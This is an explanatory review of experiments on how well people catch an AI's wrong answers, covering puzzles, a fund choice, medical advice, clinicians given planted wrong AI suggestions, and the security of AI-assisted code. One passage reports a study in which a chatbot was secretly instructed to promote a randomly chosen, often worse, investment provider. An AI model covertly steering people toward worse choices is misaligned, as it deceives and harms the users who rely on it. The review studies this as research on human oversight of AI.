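With only 30 seconds per puzzle, people rejected the chatbot's right answers slightly more often than its wrong ones. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that people screened the answers. Some of these people may have run out of time before typing anything, rather than judging the answer. Time pressure also cut the share of wrong answers that people replaced with the right one by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%.

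Payment and feedback together made participants better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. They earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each question they answered correctly, and they learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected more than twice as many wrong answers as the unpaid group and fewer right ones, so they weren't just more suspicious. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from the feedback, which would have taught people that the chatbot was often wrong. They still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers.

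People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and people with higher fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems) were less likely to. By the estimates from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, an 80% chance of following a wrong answer would be about 93% for someone whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher, and about 48% for someone whose fluid intelligence was one standard deviation higher. Fluid intelligence made no clear difference to whether people followed the chatbot in the second experiment, but it was protective when Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments. People who trusted AI more also opened the chatbot more often, so they saw more of its errors.

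Most participants don't seem to have noticed that anything was wrong. In the first experiment, those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it. People who had received more wrong answers weren't clearly less confident.

The catch rate makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was, because some people who accepted a wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone. People without the chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 31.5% when it was set to give wrong answers and 71.0% when it was set to give right ones. If the chatbot affected only the people who opened it, its wrong answers led about 27 in every 100 of them from a right answer to a wrong one, and its right answers led about 46 in every 100 from a wrong answer to a right one.

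### The same rates with fewer errors

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and people screen them as well as they did in the first experiment. They reject about 10 of the wrong answers and act on the other 40. They also reject 69 correct answers, so only about one rejection in eight is justified. Screening lowers the share of wrong answers from 5% of all the answers given to 4.3% of the answers people act on.

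This calculation assumes that the rates would stay the same, which they might not. Half of the chatbot's answers in the experiment were wrong, far more than in ordinary use. People who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them, so they might catch a smaller share of errors and also reject fewer good answers.

The type of error also matters. The wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's study were the ones people find most tempting, and an absurd answer would presumably be easier to catch. But the puzzles were unusually easy to check because each contained all the information needed to solve it, whereas a patient who asks about a drug dose can't check the answer from the question alone.

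### Choosing between two funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), economists at the University of Bayreuth, studied a decision closer to everyday life in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. They ran an online experiment in April and May 2026 with 3,700 people, 2,300 of them in the role of investors. In each of six rounds, investors received an income of 100 units and decided how much of it to put into a simulated index fund. They then chose between two providers of the same fund. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

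Which provider is better depends only on the amount invested, because market growth multiplies both balances by the same factor. Before growth, someone who invests 100 units keeps (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 with the first provider and (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 with the second. Someone who invests 45 units keeps more with the first, 39.13 against 37.83. The providers break even at about 67 units. Anyone with a calculator could find the better provider if they knew which calculation to do.

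Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. Others first consulted a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, that had hidden instructions to promote a randomly chosen provider. Among them, 87.2% chose the better provider when the chatbot promoted it, and 34.4% did when it promoted the worse one. They therefore rejected bad advice 34.4% of the time (the catch rate) and good advice 12.8% of the time (the wrongful rejection rate). Investors rejected bad advice more often than good, but those who received bad advice chose the better provider much less often than those who received none.

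Telling investors about a conflict of interest didn't help. In one version, the chatbot supposedly came from the investor's bank. Investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice, but not which choice would trigger it. When this chatbot promoted the worse provider, 35.2% of investors chose the better one, almost the same share as before.

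Human advisers working for a commission were less persuasive than the chatbot. Investors rejected 48.8% of their bad recommendations, but also 19.9% of their good ones. Investors rejected 38.4% of the bad recommendations from a smaller group of people who said they worked as financial advisers, which was closer to the rate for the chatbot.

Being able to choose well without advice gave people little protection against bad advice. Among people who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better provider without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many of these people may have simply chosen the provider with the lower management fee, which happened to be the better one for the amount they had invested. People who chose that way would have little basis for rejecting a fluent argument for the other provider.

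The bad advice in this experiment was deliberate. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model neutrally which provider was better, it answered correctly in 99% of 1,000 test cases. The catch rate therefore measures how often people resist deliberate persuasion, and they might do better against accidental errors. Investors who heard the bad advice were slightly less satisfied with it, at 3.75 out of 5 compared with 4.08 for the good advice, so some may have sensed a problem.

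### Judging medical answers

Researchers can't ethically let people act on medical advice known to be harmful, so they often ask what people would do. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions that patients had asked on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. They had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions, and four physicians rated its answers for accuracy. The researchers selected 30 high-accuracy and 30 low-accuracy AI answers, along with 30 answers by doctors.

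In the main comparison, 96 people each read ten questions with answers, without knowing who or what had written them. They judged 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. If they had acted on exactly the answers they called valid, they would have rejected 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers and wrongly rejected 5% of the high-accuracy ones.

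People also imagined themselves as the patient and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to follow the advice. The averages were 3.85 for low-accuracy AI answers, 4.00 for high-accuracy AI answers and 3.68 for doctors' answers, and the differences could be due to chance.

These results are weaker evidence than the choices in the other experiments. The participants had neither the illness nor any reason to look it up. "Low accuracy" could also include an answer that one physician called accurate and the other three called "maybe" accurate, and accepting such an answer isn't clearly a mistake. The study does suggest that lay readers have trouble seeing differences in quality that physicians can see. Newer models also write more fluently than GPT-3 did.

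### Would higher stakes make people more careful?

People may not bother to check a puzzle because nothing bad happens if they get it wrong. The third puzzle experiment partly supports this objection, since the group with payment and feedback caught twice as many errors. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested the effect of payment without feedback.

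The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the AI model used in the experiments almost always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining.

When no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. With AI, they were also much less willing to admit they didn't know an answer. In the last experiment, which showed the AI's answer automatically, people with AI and no money at stake declined to answer 1% of the time, compared with 35% for those without AI.

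Marcoccia and colleagues don't report a catch rate (how often people rejected the AI's wrong answers), but their figures give a minimum, since anyone who answered correctly or declined hadn't adopted the wrong answer. In the last experiment, 7% of answers were correct and people declined 1% of the time, so the catch rate was at least 8%. With money at stake, the figures were 14% and 7%, so it was at least 21%. The true rates are higher, because some people must have rejected the AI's answer and guessed wrong. The AI gave almost no correct advice, so these rates can't be compared with how often people rejected correct advice.

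All of these sums are small. The Bayreuth investors also had real money at stake, but at average market growth, choosing the worse provider cost them less than 10 pence. The experiments show that small rewards help but that people still miss many errors. They don't show what people would do with their savings at risk, and neither does the UK trial of personal advice, because almost all of that advice was harmless.

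A person with a lot to lose can check advice in ways that participants in an experiment often can't, such as calling a pharmacist or asking a friend who knows about leases. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. Experiments like this measure how well people judge an answer by reading and thinking about it, so they may underestimate how well people screen advice when they can look it up.

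Little is known about how often people check AI answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments with inaccurate AI answers and distinguishes between being skeptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. Nearly every study in the review measured reliance, but few directly measured skepticism or verification. Studies of customers using a real company's chatbot are rare.

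### When following the chatbot is reasonable

Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer uncritically "cognitive surrender", but they write that it is "not inherently irrational". Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of their research for managers, makes the same point about well-defined tasks in which AI is more accurate than people. Their experiments also can't show that everyone who followed a wrong answer did so uncritically, because some may have thought about the puzzle and made the same mistake themselves.

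Users have more reason to defer to a chatbot when it is rarely wrong. The average participant solved fewer than half of the puzzles alone, but could be right 95% of the time by copying a chatbot that is wrong on only 50 questions in 1,000. Screening at the rates in the first experiment would reject 10 of the 50 wrong answers, but also 69 of the 950 right ones. That is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer does at least about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may well be true for a drug dose but not for a film quiz.

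This argument suggests that readers are being sensible, but it also weakens the claim that they prevent harm. Someone who sensibly accepts everything from a very reliable source catches none of its rare errors. As AI becomes more accurate, people have better reasons not to check it, so they may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

Deference also makes sense only if people have some idea how reliable the source is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can judge this. Students first answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot, which argued for an answer chosen by the researchers. On the first four questions, the chatbot was right every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

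In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the students had been very unsure about. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot persuaded 95% of them if it had been right every time and 61% if it had been wrong every time. When they got no feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

Students without feedback rated the always-wrong chatbot as making more errors than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). They seem to have suspected that something was wrong but followed its advice anyway. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants' deference can't have been sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But those participants got no feedback either, and a person can reasonably rely on an unreliable source if they don't know it is unreliable. In that case, their failure was that they didn't recognize the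 AI's unreliability from its answers.

### Trust in the researchers' tool

Participants may also assume that researchers wouldn't give them a broken tool, which would make them look more gullible in the laboratory than they are at home. Jones and colleagues reduced this problem by warning students that the adviser might be wrong and telling them to think critically. They also disclosed in the first experiment's consent form that the study involved some deception.

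Their third experiment, with 420 students, is a better test. This time the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with it, while others saw only a one-line message with the supposedly correct answer. After the conversation, 42% of students changed their minds, compared with 17% after the message. If students had changed their minds only because they trusted the researchers' tool, the message should have worked about as well as the conversation.

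The laboratory setting may partly explain why people accept wrong advice, but people trust chatbots outside the laboratory too. When a chatbot comes from a well-known company and has been right all week, its users have good reason to expect the next answer to be right. A good record can also make wrong advice much more persuasive. Among students who had a conversation with a chatbot and received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer when the chatbot had been right four times in a row, compared with 21% when it had been wrong four times.

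Whether people screened the advice at all depended heavily on what they already knew. Jones and colleagues opened the conversations with questions that students had answered confidently. When the chatbot disagreed with them on the first question, 16% of students rejected its answer if it was right and 43% if it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure about, students with feedback rejected 24% of the chatbot's right answers and 18% of its wrong ones. That difference could be due to chance, but the students weren't screening the advice on the questions where they most needed help.

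## Do trained professionals catch the errors?

Most people in those experiments were answering questions outside their own field, so the results may be a poor guide to how a radiologist treats advice about a scan. Hospitals generally use AI to advise clinicians, who make the final decision and remain responsible for it. That protects patients from the AI's mistakes only if clinicians notice them. Clinicians have an advantage over a layperson with a chatbot, since they can often work out the answer without help.

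### From cockpits to clinics

The study of automation bias began in aviation, where the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea in the 1990s. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong cue, such as shutting down a healthy engine because a display shows a fire warning. An error of omission is missing a problem that the machine didn't flag, such as a loss of height that sets off no alarm.

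In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training doesn't prevent it.

Clinicians faced this problem long before chatbots, with software that interpreted heart tracings or advised on prescriptions. In 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed the research and proposed measuring automation bias by counting how often clinicians who were right without help switch to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice.

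According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), that figure was 6% to 11% in the studies in Goddard's review. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. This increase is relative, so a clinician who would misjudge 20 cases in 100 without advice would misjudge about 25 with wrong advice.

Both figures concern errors of commission, which are easier to study because a researcher can plant a wrong suggestion and see who follows it. To catch an omission, a clinician has to search the whole scan as carefully as if there were no AI, which removes much of the reason for having one. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which readers became much less accurate when the AI missed a cancer.

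### Mammograms, case histories and wounds

Radiologists often followed wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). The 27 participants assigned each mammogram a standard category for how suspicious it looked. They also saw a category that supposedly came from an AI, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

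A radiologist who chose a wrong category after a right suggestion must have rejected the suggestion, so the wrongful rejection rate was 20.3% for the inexperienced radiologists and 17.7% for the very experienced ones. The catch rate was at least 19.8% for the inexperienced and 45.5% for the very experienced. The true catch rates could be higher because, as with the film questions, someone could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category.

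The very experienced radiologists screened the advice, but they still chose a wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The figures provide no evidence that the inexperienced radiologists screened it. The wrong suggestions may not have caused every error, since radiologists misjudge some mammograms without advice.

Physicians who had trained in the use of AI also did worse when its advice was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians could see the original recommendations.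 For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians who received advice with no planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received planted errors in three of their six cases. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the second group. If these averages cover all six cases, they understate the effect of the errors, because the second group received good advice on the other three. In that case, if the second group did as well as the first on the cases with good advice, its first choice was correct only about 62% of the time on the cases with planted errors.

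Even the 62% figure includes physicians who never saw the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. The rest avoided its errors without having to recognize them, so the figure for those who did consult it was probably below 62%. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians given the flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

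In a much larger study, *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (2026), Kücking, Busch and colleagues asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened by moisture). They did this first without help and then with an AI's recommendations, some of which were wrong. The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high with a correct recommendation as with an incorrect one. For example, if participants were right half the time with incorrect recommendations, they would be right about 91% of the time with correct ones.

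Participants who had done well without AI had 2.4 times the odds of being correct, and longer work experience was associated with odds 1.9 times as high. Both factors mattered much less than whether the advice was right. Kücking and colleagues found no clear relationship between accuracy and trust in AI, although trust was a good predictor of who followed wrong answers in the puzzle experiments. Overall, adding the AI made no clear difference to participants' accuracy.

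These results don't show that experienced clinicians were better at spotting bad advice, because a nurse who has seen thousands of wounds will be right more often whether or not the AI agrees. The participants may also have had little reason to suspect the advice. In an earlier wound study, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking et al. told participants that they would receive recommendations but not that some could be wrong.

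### Pathologists who kept their own answers

Pathologists seem at first to have done much better. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of tissue. Just over half had more than 15 years of experience. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. The estimates came from a working AI system rather than being invented, and they were highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the others.

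Pathologists estimate the share of tumor cells in a sample partly because a genetic test may need a minimum share to give a reliable result. For one kind of DNA sequencing, the minimum is 25%. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true share.

The 28 participants each assessed 20 images with the AI's help, making 560 estimates in total. In 38 of these, or about 7%, a participant who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side of 25%, agreeing with the AI. In another 29, a participant who had been wrong switched to the right side. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own assessments, whether or not the AI was right.

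The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so it doesn't mean that the pathologists caught 93% of the AI's errors. Calculating the share they caught would require the number of estimates for which the AI was wrong, which the article doesn't report.

The catch rate could vary widely with the number of images the AI got wrong, meaning it was on the wrong side of 25%. A single image can account for at most 28 of the 38 harmful switches, one for each participant, so the AI must have been wrong on at least two. If it was wrong on exactly two, participants saw wrong advice 56 times and switched to the wrong answer 68% of the time, so the catch rate would be at most 32%. If it was wrong on ten, they saw wrong advice 280 times and switched 14% of the time, so the catch rate would be at most 86%.

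Even these figures are upper limits, because the 38 switches leave out participants who made the same mistake as the AI from the start and so acted on a wrong output without changing their answers. Goddard's measure is designed to isolate the errors that the AI caused, so it excludes these participants. A catch rate has to include them, because someone who already shares the AI's mistake won't catch it.

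Other results from the experiment suggest that participants could tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 in their final answer when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away.

Some of that difference would probably have appeared without any screening. Someone whose first estimate was far off is likely to do better on a second attempt, which also brings them closer to any AI estimate that is more accurate than their first. Nobody in the experiment repeated the task without AI, so we can't tell how much participants would have changed their answers anyway. Some of the switches across the 25% line may also have had nothing to do with the AI.

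Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Participants made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but their wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19 points otherwise. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, which would protect them from its errors but also make them miss some of its good advice.

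### The diagnosis a physician would have made anyway

A physician who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI may have copied it or made the same mistake independently. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what physicians would have done without the advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this by running the AI in every consultation but hiding its suggestions in some.

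Thirteen family physicians in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose conditions the researchers had chosen to be hard to diagnose. An AI listened and proposed diagnoses, which the physicians could see in 140 of the 260 consultations. Its main suggestion was wrong in 51 of those 140 and in 47 of the other 120.

Physicians' first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 cases (57%) when they could see the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 cases (40%) when it was hidden. The 57% alone would therefore overstate how much they relied on the suggestions. Seeing a suggestion might explain only about 17 percentage points of that figure, and even that difference could be due to chance.

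Cusacovich and colleagues also report how often physicians agreed with the AI when it was right. The table, based on the study's counts, shows how often physicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's suggestion.

| Could physicians see the AI's suggestion? | Differed when the AI was wrong | Differed when the AI was right | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 43% (22 of 51) | 18% (16 of 89) | 25 |
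| No | 60% (28 of 47) | 36% (26 of 73) | 24 |

When physicians could see the AI's suggestion, they rejected it 43% of the time when it was wrong (the catch rate) and 18% of the time when it was right (the wrongful rejection rate), so they did screen the advice. If the AI had acted alone, all 51 of its wrong diagnoses would have stood. But the gap between the two rates was almost the same when physicians couldn't see the suggestion. Seeing it made them about 17 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

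The numbers are small, but the physicians seem to have resisted bad advice by drawing on their own knowledge of the case rather than by spotting faults in the advice. If so, professionals will catch few errors in cases they couldn't have handled alone.

The AI still helped overall. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 75% of consultations with the AI, compared with 65% without it. This comparison may overstate the AI's benefit, because the researchers told physicians not to use other reference sources.

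### In working hospitals

Experiments with simulated cases can't show how physicians treat advice during a normal working day. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. A chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then wrote a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

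Tao and colleagues compared physicians' notes on patients who had used the chatbot with their notes on other patients, which should have differed if physicians were copying the chatbot's conclusions. A program they trained to tell the two sets apart did no better than chance, and they found no clear difference in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments. They interpret this as strong evidence that physicians weren't directly adopting the chatbot's content.

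The result is reassuring about copying, but it doesn't measure how often physicians catch errors. The researchers didn't plant any errors, and the chatbot's reports contradicted the physicians' notes in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases. In many other cases, the physician had left that part of the notes blank. If the chatbot usually suggested what the physician would have written anyway, the notes would look the same whether physicians adopted its suggestions, checked them or ignored them.

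The researchers also made copying difficult by displaying the report on the patient's phone. Physicians read it for an average of 15 seconds, which left little time to check it. Some may still have used the chatbot's suggestions. Of the 72 physicians who found the chatbot useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features.

Professionals can also lose a lot by ignoring good advice. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for physicians without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with GPT-4 may have rejected many correct answers. Some may also have failed to get good advice, rather than wrongly rejecting it, because they never asked the question that would have produced the correct answer.

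The best evidence from practice comes from breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. They might have been more common if radiologists had stopped looking carefully wherever the AI flagged nothing.

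The trial shows that radiologists and a good AI can work well together, but not how often the radiologists corrected the AI. An accurate AI could have produced the same result even if they rarely overruled it. Sánchez considers the evidence that AI helps with this kind of detection stronger than the evidence that relying on it does harm, which comes from single studies or weaker designs.

One of those weaker studies suggests that professionals could become less able to catch errors over time. After doctors began to use AI routinely in colonoscopies, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Something else may have changed over the same period, so AI may not be the cause. But if what the physicians in Spain already knew protected them, a loss of skill would weaken that protection.

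### Why the results differ

The participants' connection to the task may explain part of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. In all four that didn't, experts did tasks from their own field. Five of the studies that found bias recruited people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays small sums for short tasks, to make decisions in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave experts tasks outside their work.

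Three more studies tested experts on their own kind of work and found much weaker evidence of automation bias. These groups add up to ten studies rather than nine, so the survey may count one twice.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people don't review an AI's advice properly unless they have an incentive to. This is plausible, but expertise, motivation and the type of task all varied between the studies, so the survey can't show which mattered. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions were also experts doing their own kind of work, so familiarity with the task isn't enough to prevent automation bias.

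Incentives may differ even among professionals. The pathologists were unpaid, according to *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on their experiment. The researchers note that participants may have been less diligent than in their everyday work, partly because the images came without any clinical background. A physician with a real patient has much more reason to be careful, but the specialists in China saw each patient for only three or four minutes.

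The pathologists had also made their own judgments before they saw the AI's answer. Ziadeh and Knoche cite research in which people relied more on an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own hypothesis. However, the physicians and nurses in the wound study also began without AI, and the advice still strongly affected them. A first judgment probably helps most when the person is confident in it and remembers it, and the pathologists may not have remembered theirs after two weeks.

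How an AI presents its reasons may matter too. In a study reported by LMU Klinikum (2026), radiologists were more likely to recognize an AI's errors when it explained its diagnosis step by step.

On harder tasks, professionals have less knowledge to check the advice against. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. In the Spanish simulation, AI raised accuracy by 44 percentage points on the hardest quarter of the cases and lowered it by 8 points on the easiest quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases by how often physicians without AI had failed them, which probably exaggerates the contrast. Still, professionals are likely to be least able to correct an AI in the cases where they most need one.

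The AI's error rate also varied widely between experiments. It was wrong on 30% of the mammograms, on half of the cases for one group of physicians in Pakistan, and in 38% of the Spanish consultations. Clinicians would probably stop using a tool they knew failed that often, but these participants had no feedback to learn from. Clinicians, like ordinary users, might catch a smaller share of a tool's errors when they rarely see it fail.

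The AI's error rate also affects any figure that uses all assessments as its denominator, as the pathologists' 7% does. The very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category for 54.5% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Since 30% of the suggestions were wrong, these mistakes amount to about 16% of all their readings. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, the figure would have been 2.7%. They would then have looked more careful than the pathologists without being any better at catching wrong suggestions than they actually were.

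## What happens when the output is code or a command?

Most advice takes some work to act on, and people may reconsider while doing it. Someone who gets bad advice about a wound or a fund, for example, still has to dress the wound or buy the fund. Code takes almost no further work. Someone who copies a command from a chatbot into a terminal, the window where a computer takes typed instructions, only has to press Enter to run it. The computer then carries out the whole command, including any part the person didn't read or understand.

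Programmers can also test code by running it and then discard it, which people can't do with most other advice, such as a drug dose. This makes many faults easy to catch, but when the code deletes files or installs software, the test itself does the damage. Because people often check code by running it, code is the hardest case for the assumption that text is safer than action.

### Checking by running

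In a survey in the summer of 2025, scientists who write code, most of them at American universities, described one recent task they had used an AI tool for and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty sorted 506 of these accounts by the checks people mentioned in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026). Many people mentioned more than one check.

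| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart the code produced | 16.2% |
| Relied on knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or another person | 2.0% |

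People reported only what they remembered and thought worth writing down, so some who didn't mention reading the code probably glanced through it. The figure for running it is certainly too low, because the researchers didn't count someone who mentioned only looking at a chart, which requires running the code.

A few people described becoming less careful. One said that the longer they worked on a program and the more complicated it got, the less of the code they read and the more they just ran it to see what happened. Another usually reviewed code only after seeing that it worked, and said, "I guess I am frequently running untested code".

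Running code reveals some faults more readily than others. People who had asked for help with an error message were the most likely to rely only on running the code (31 of 88), which is fairly sensible, since they can see whether the message goes away. But a program that merges two tables of patient records can drop a tenth of the patients and still finish without an error message, and the person will notice the mistake only if they know what the result should look like. One scientist handled this well by making two tiny files for which the right answer was obvious and running the code on those first. But 26 of the 121 people who used AI to handle data mentioned no check except running the code.

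A run can also have effects of its own, as the examples below illustrate.

| What the code does | What a run shows if the code is wrong | What the run itself does |
|---|---|---|
| Draws a chart | Usually a chart that looks odd | Nothing lasting |
| Merges two data tables | Often nothing, unless the person knows the right answer | Nothing lasting, if the original files survive |
| Lets customers log in to a website | Often nothing, because honest users can log in | Little in a private test |
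| Deletes old files | That the wrong files are gone | Deletes them |
| Installs software | Often nothing | Gives a stranger's code access to the computer |
| Sends data to a website | Perhaps a message that the transfer succeeded | Sends data that nobody can call back |

People act on an AI-generated chart or merged table when they publish it or use it to make a decision. Running the code before then can raise the catch rate, because they can still stop an error. But running a command that deletes files is already acting on it. Anyone whose only check is to run such commands has a catch rate of zero, however carefully they inspect the result. They may still limit the damage by restoring a backup. They could also try the command on a copy of the folder first, but probably only people who already suspect it is dangerous will bother.

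The survey also gives a reason not to rely on programmers' confidence in their own checking. O'Brien and colleagues asked people how confident they were that they could evaluate the AI's output. Their confidence had no clear relationship to which checks they reported or how many. People were more confident in their evaluation if they were confident in the tool or in their ability to do the task alone. Those with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves, while those with more experience tended to trust themselves more. The researchers didn't check whether the scientists' code was right, so we don't know from the survey whether the confident ones caught more errors.

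### Code that works but isn't secure

Running code is a particularly poor way to check its security. A login page with a hole that lets attackers in can still work perfectly for the programmer who tests it and for every honest customer, so the flaw only shows when somebody looks for it.

The best-known experiment on this is now mainly of historical interest. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks in which security mattered. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web.

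On four of the five tasks, people with the assistant wrote secure answers less often than people without it. Their success rates ranged from 3% to 36%, compared with 21% to 50% for the others. In the task of adding a student to a database, 36% of people with the assistant left the database open to a well-known attack, compared with 7% of those without it. The fifth task, in the language C, showed no clear difference. Combining all five tasks and adjusting for differences in experience gave a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

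On every task, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their answer was secure. One participant said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". Another received code that produced an error because it didn't load a library it needed. The participant identified the missing library from the error message, added it, wrote some tests and submitted the code after it passed. These checks were conscientious, but they only tested whether the code worked, and the code was insecure.

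Other experiments haven't consistently found that AI makes people's code less secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two of them. In one experiment of 58 students, those who used Codex introduced at most 10% more critical security bugs than those who didn't. In the other, 25 students and professionals wrote more secure code with GitHub Copilot, but only on the harder problem.

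Mousavi and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 44 professional developers hired through a freelancing website. Each developer did one task with Copilot, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a different task without it. The two tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to let an app count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. The researchers told the developers that they would evaluate both whether the code worked and whether it was secure.

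None of the programs assessed for security was fully secure, with or without Copilot, and Copilot made no significant difference to the number or kind of security mistakes. It did make developers much more productive. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, in an average of 23 minutes, compared with 10 of 22 without it, in an average of 62 minutes. This can increase the total harm even if AI code is no worse than human code, because a program can only expose someone's email if it runs, and Copilot doubled the number of working programs on this task.

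Few developers knew that their code had problems. When asked after each task, they disagreed that they had solved it securely only 3 times out of 44 with Copilot and 8 times out of 44 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard was demanding, and some protections were missing from every program in both groups. I think this is mainly because the developers didn't know about those protections, not because Copilot led them to leave them out. The family physicians in Spain seemed to resist a wrong diagnosis by drawing on what they already knew about the case, but a developer who has never heard of a protection can't notice that the AI left it out.

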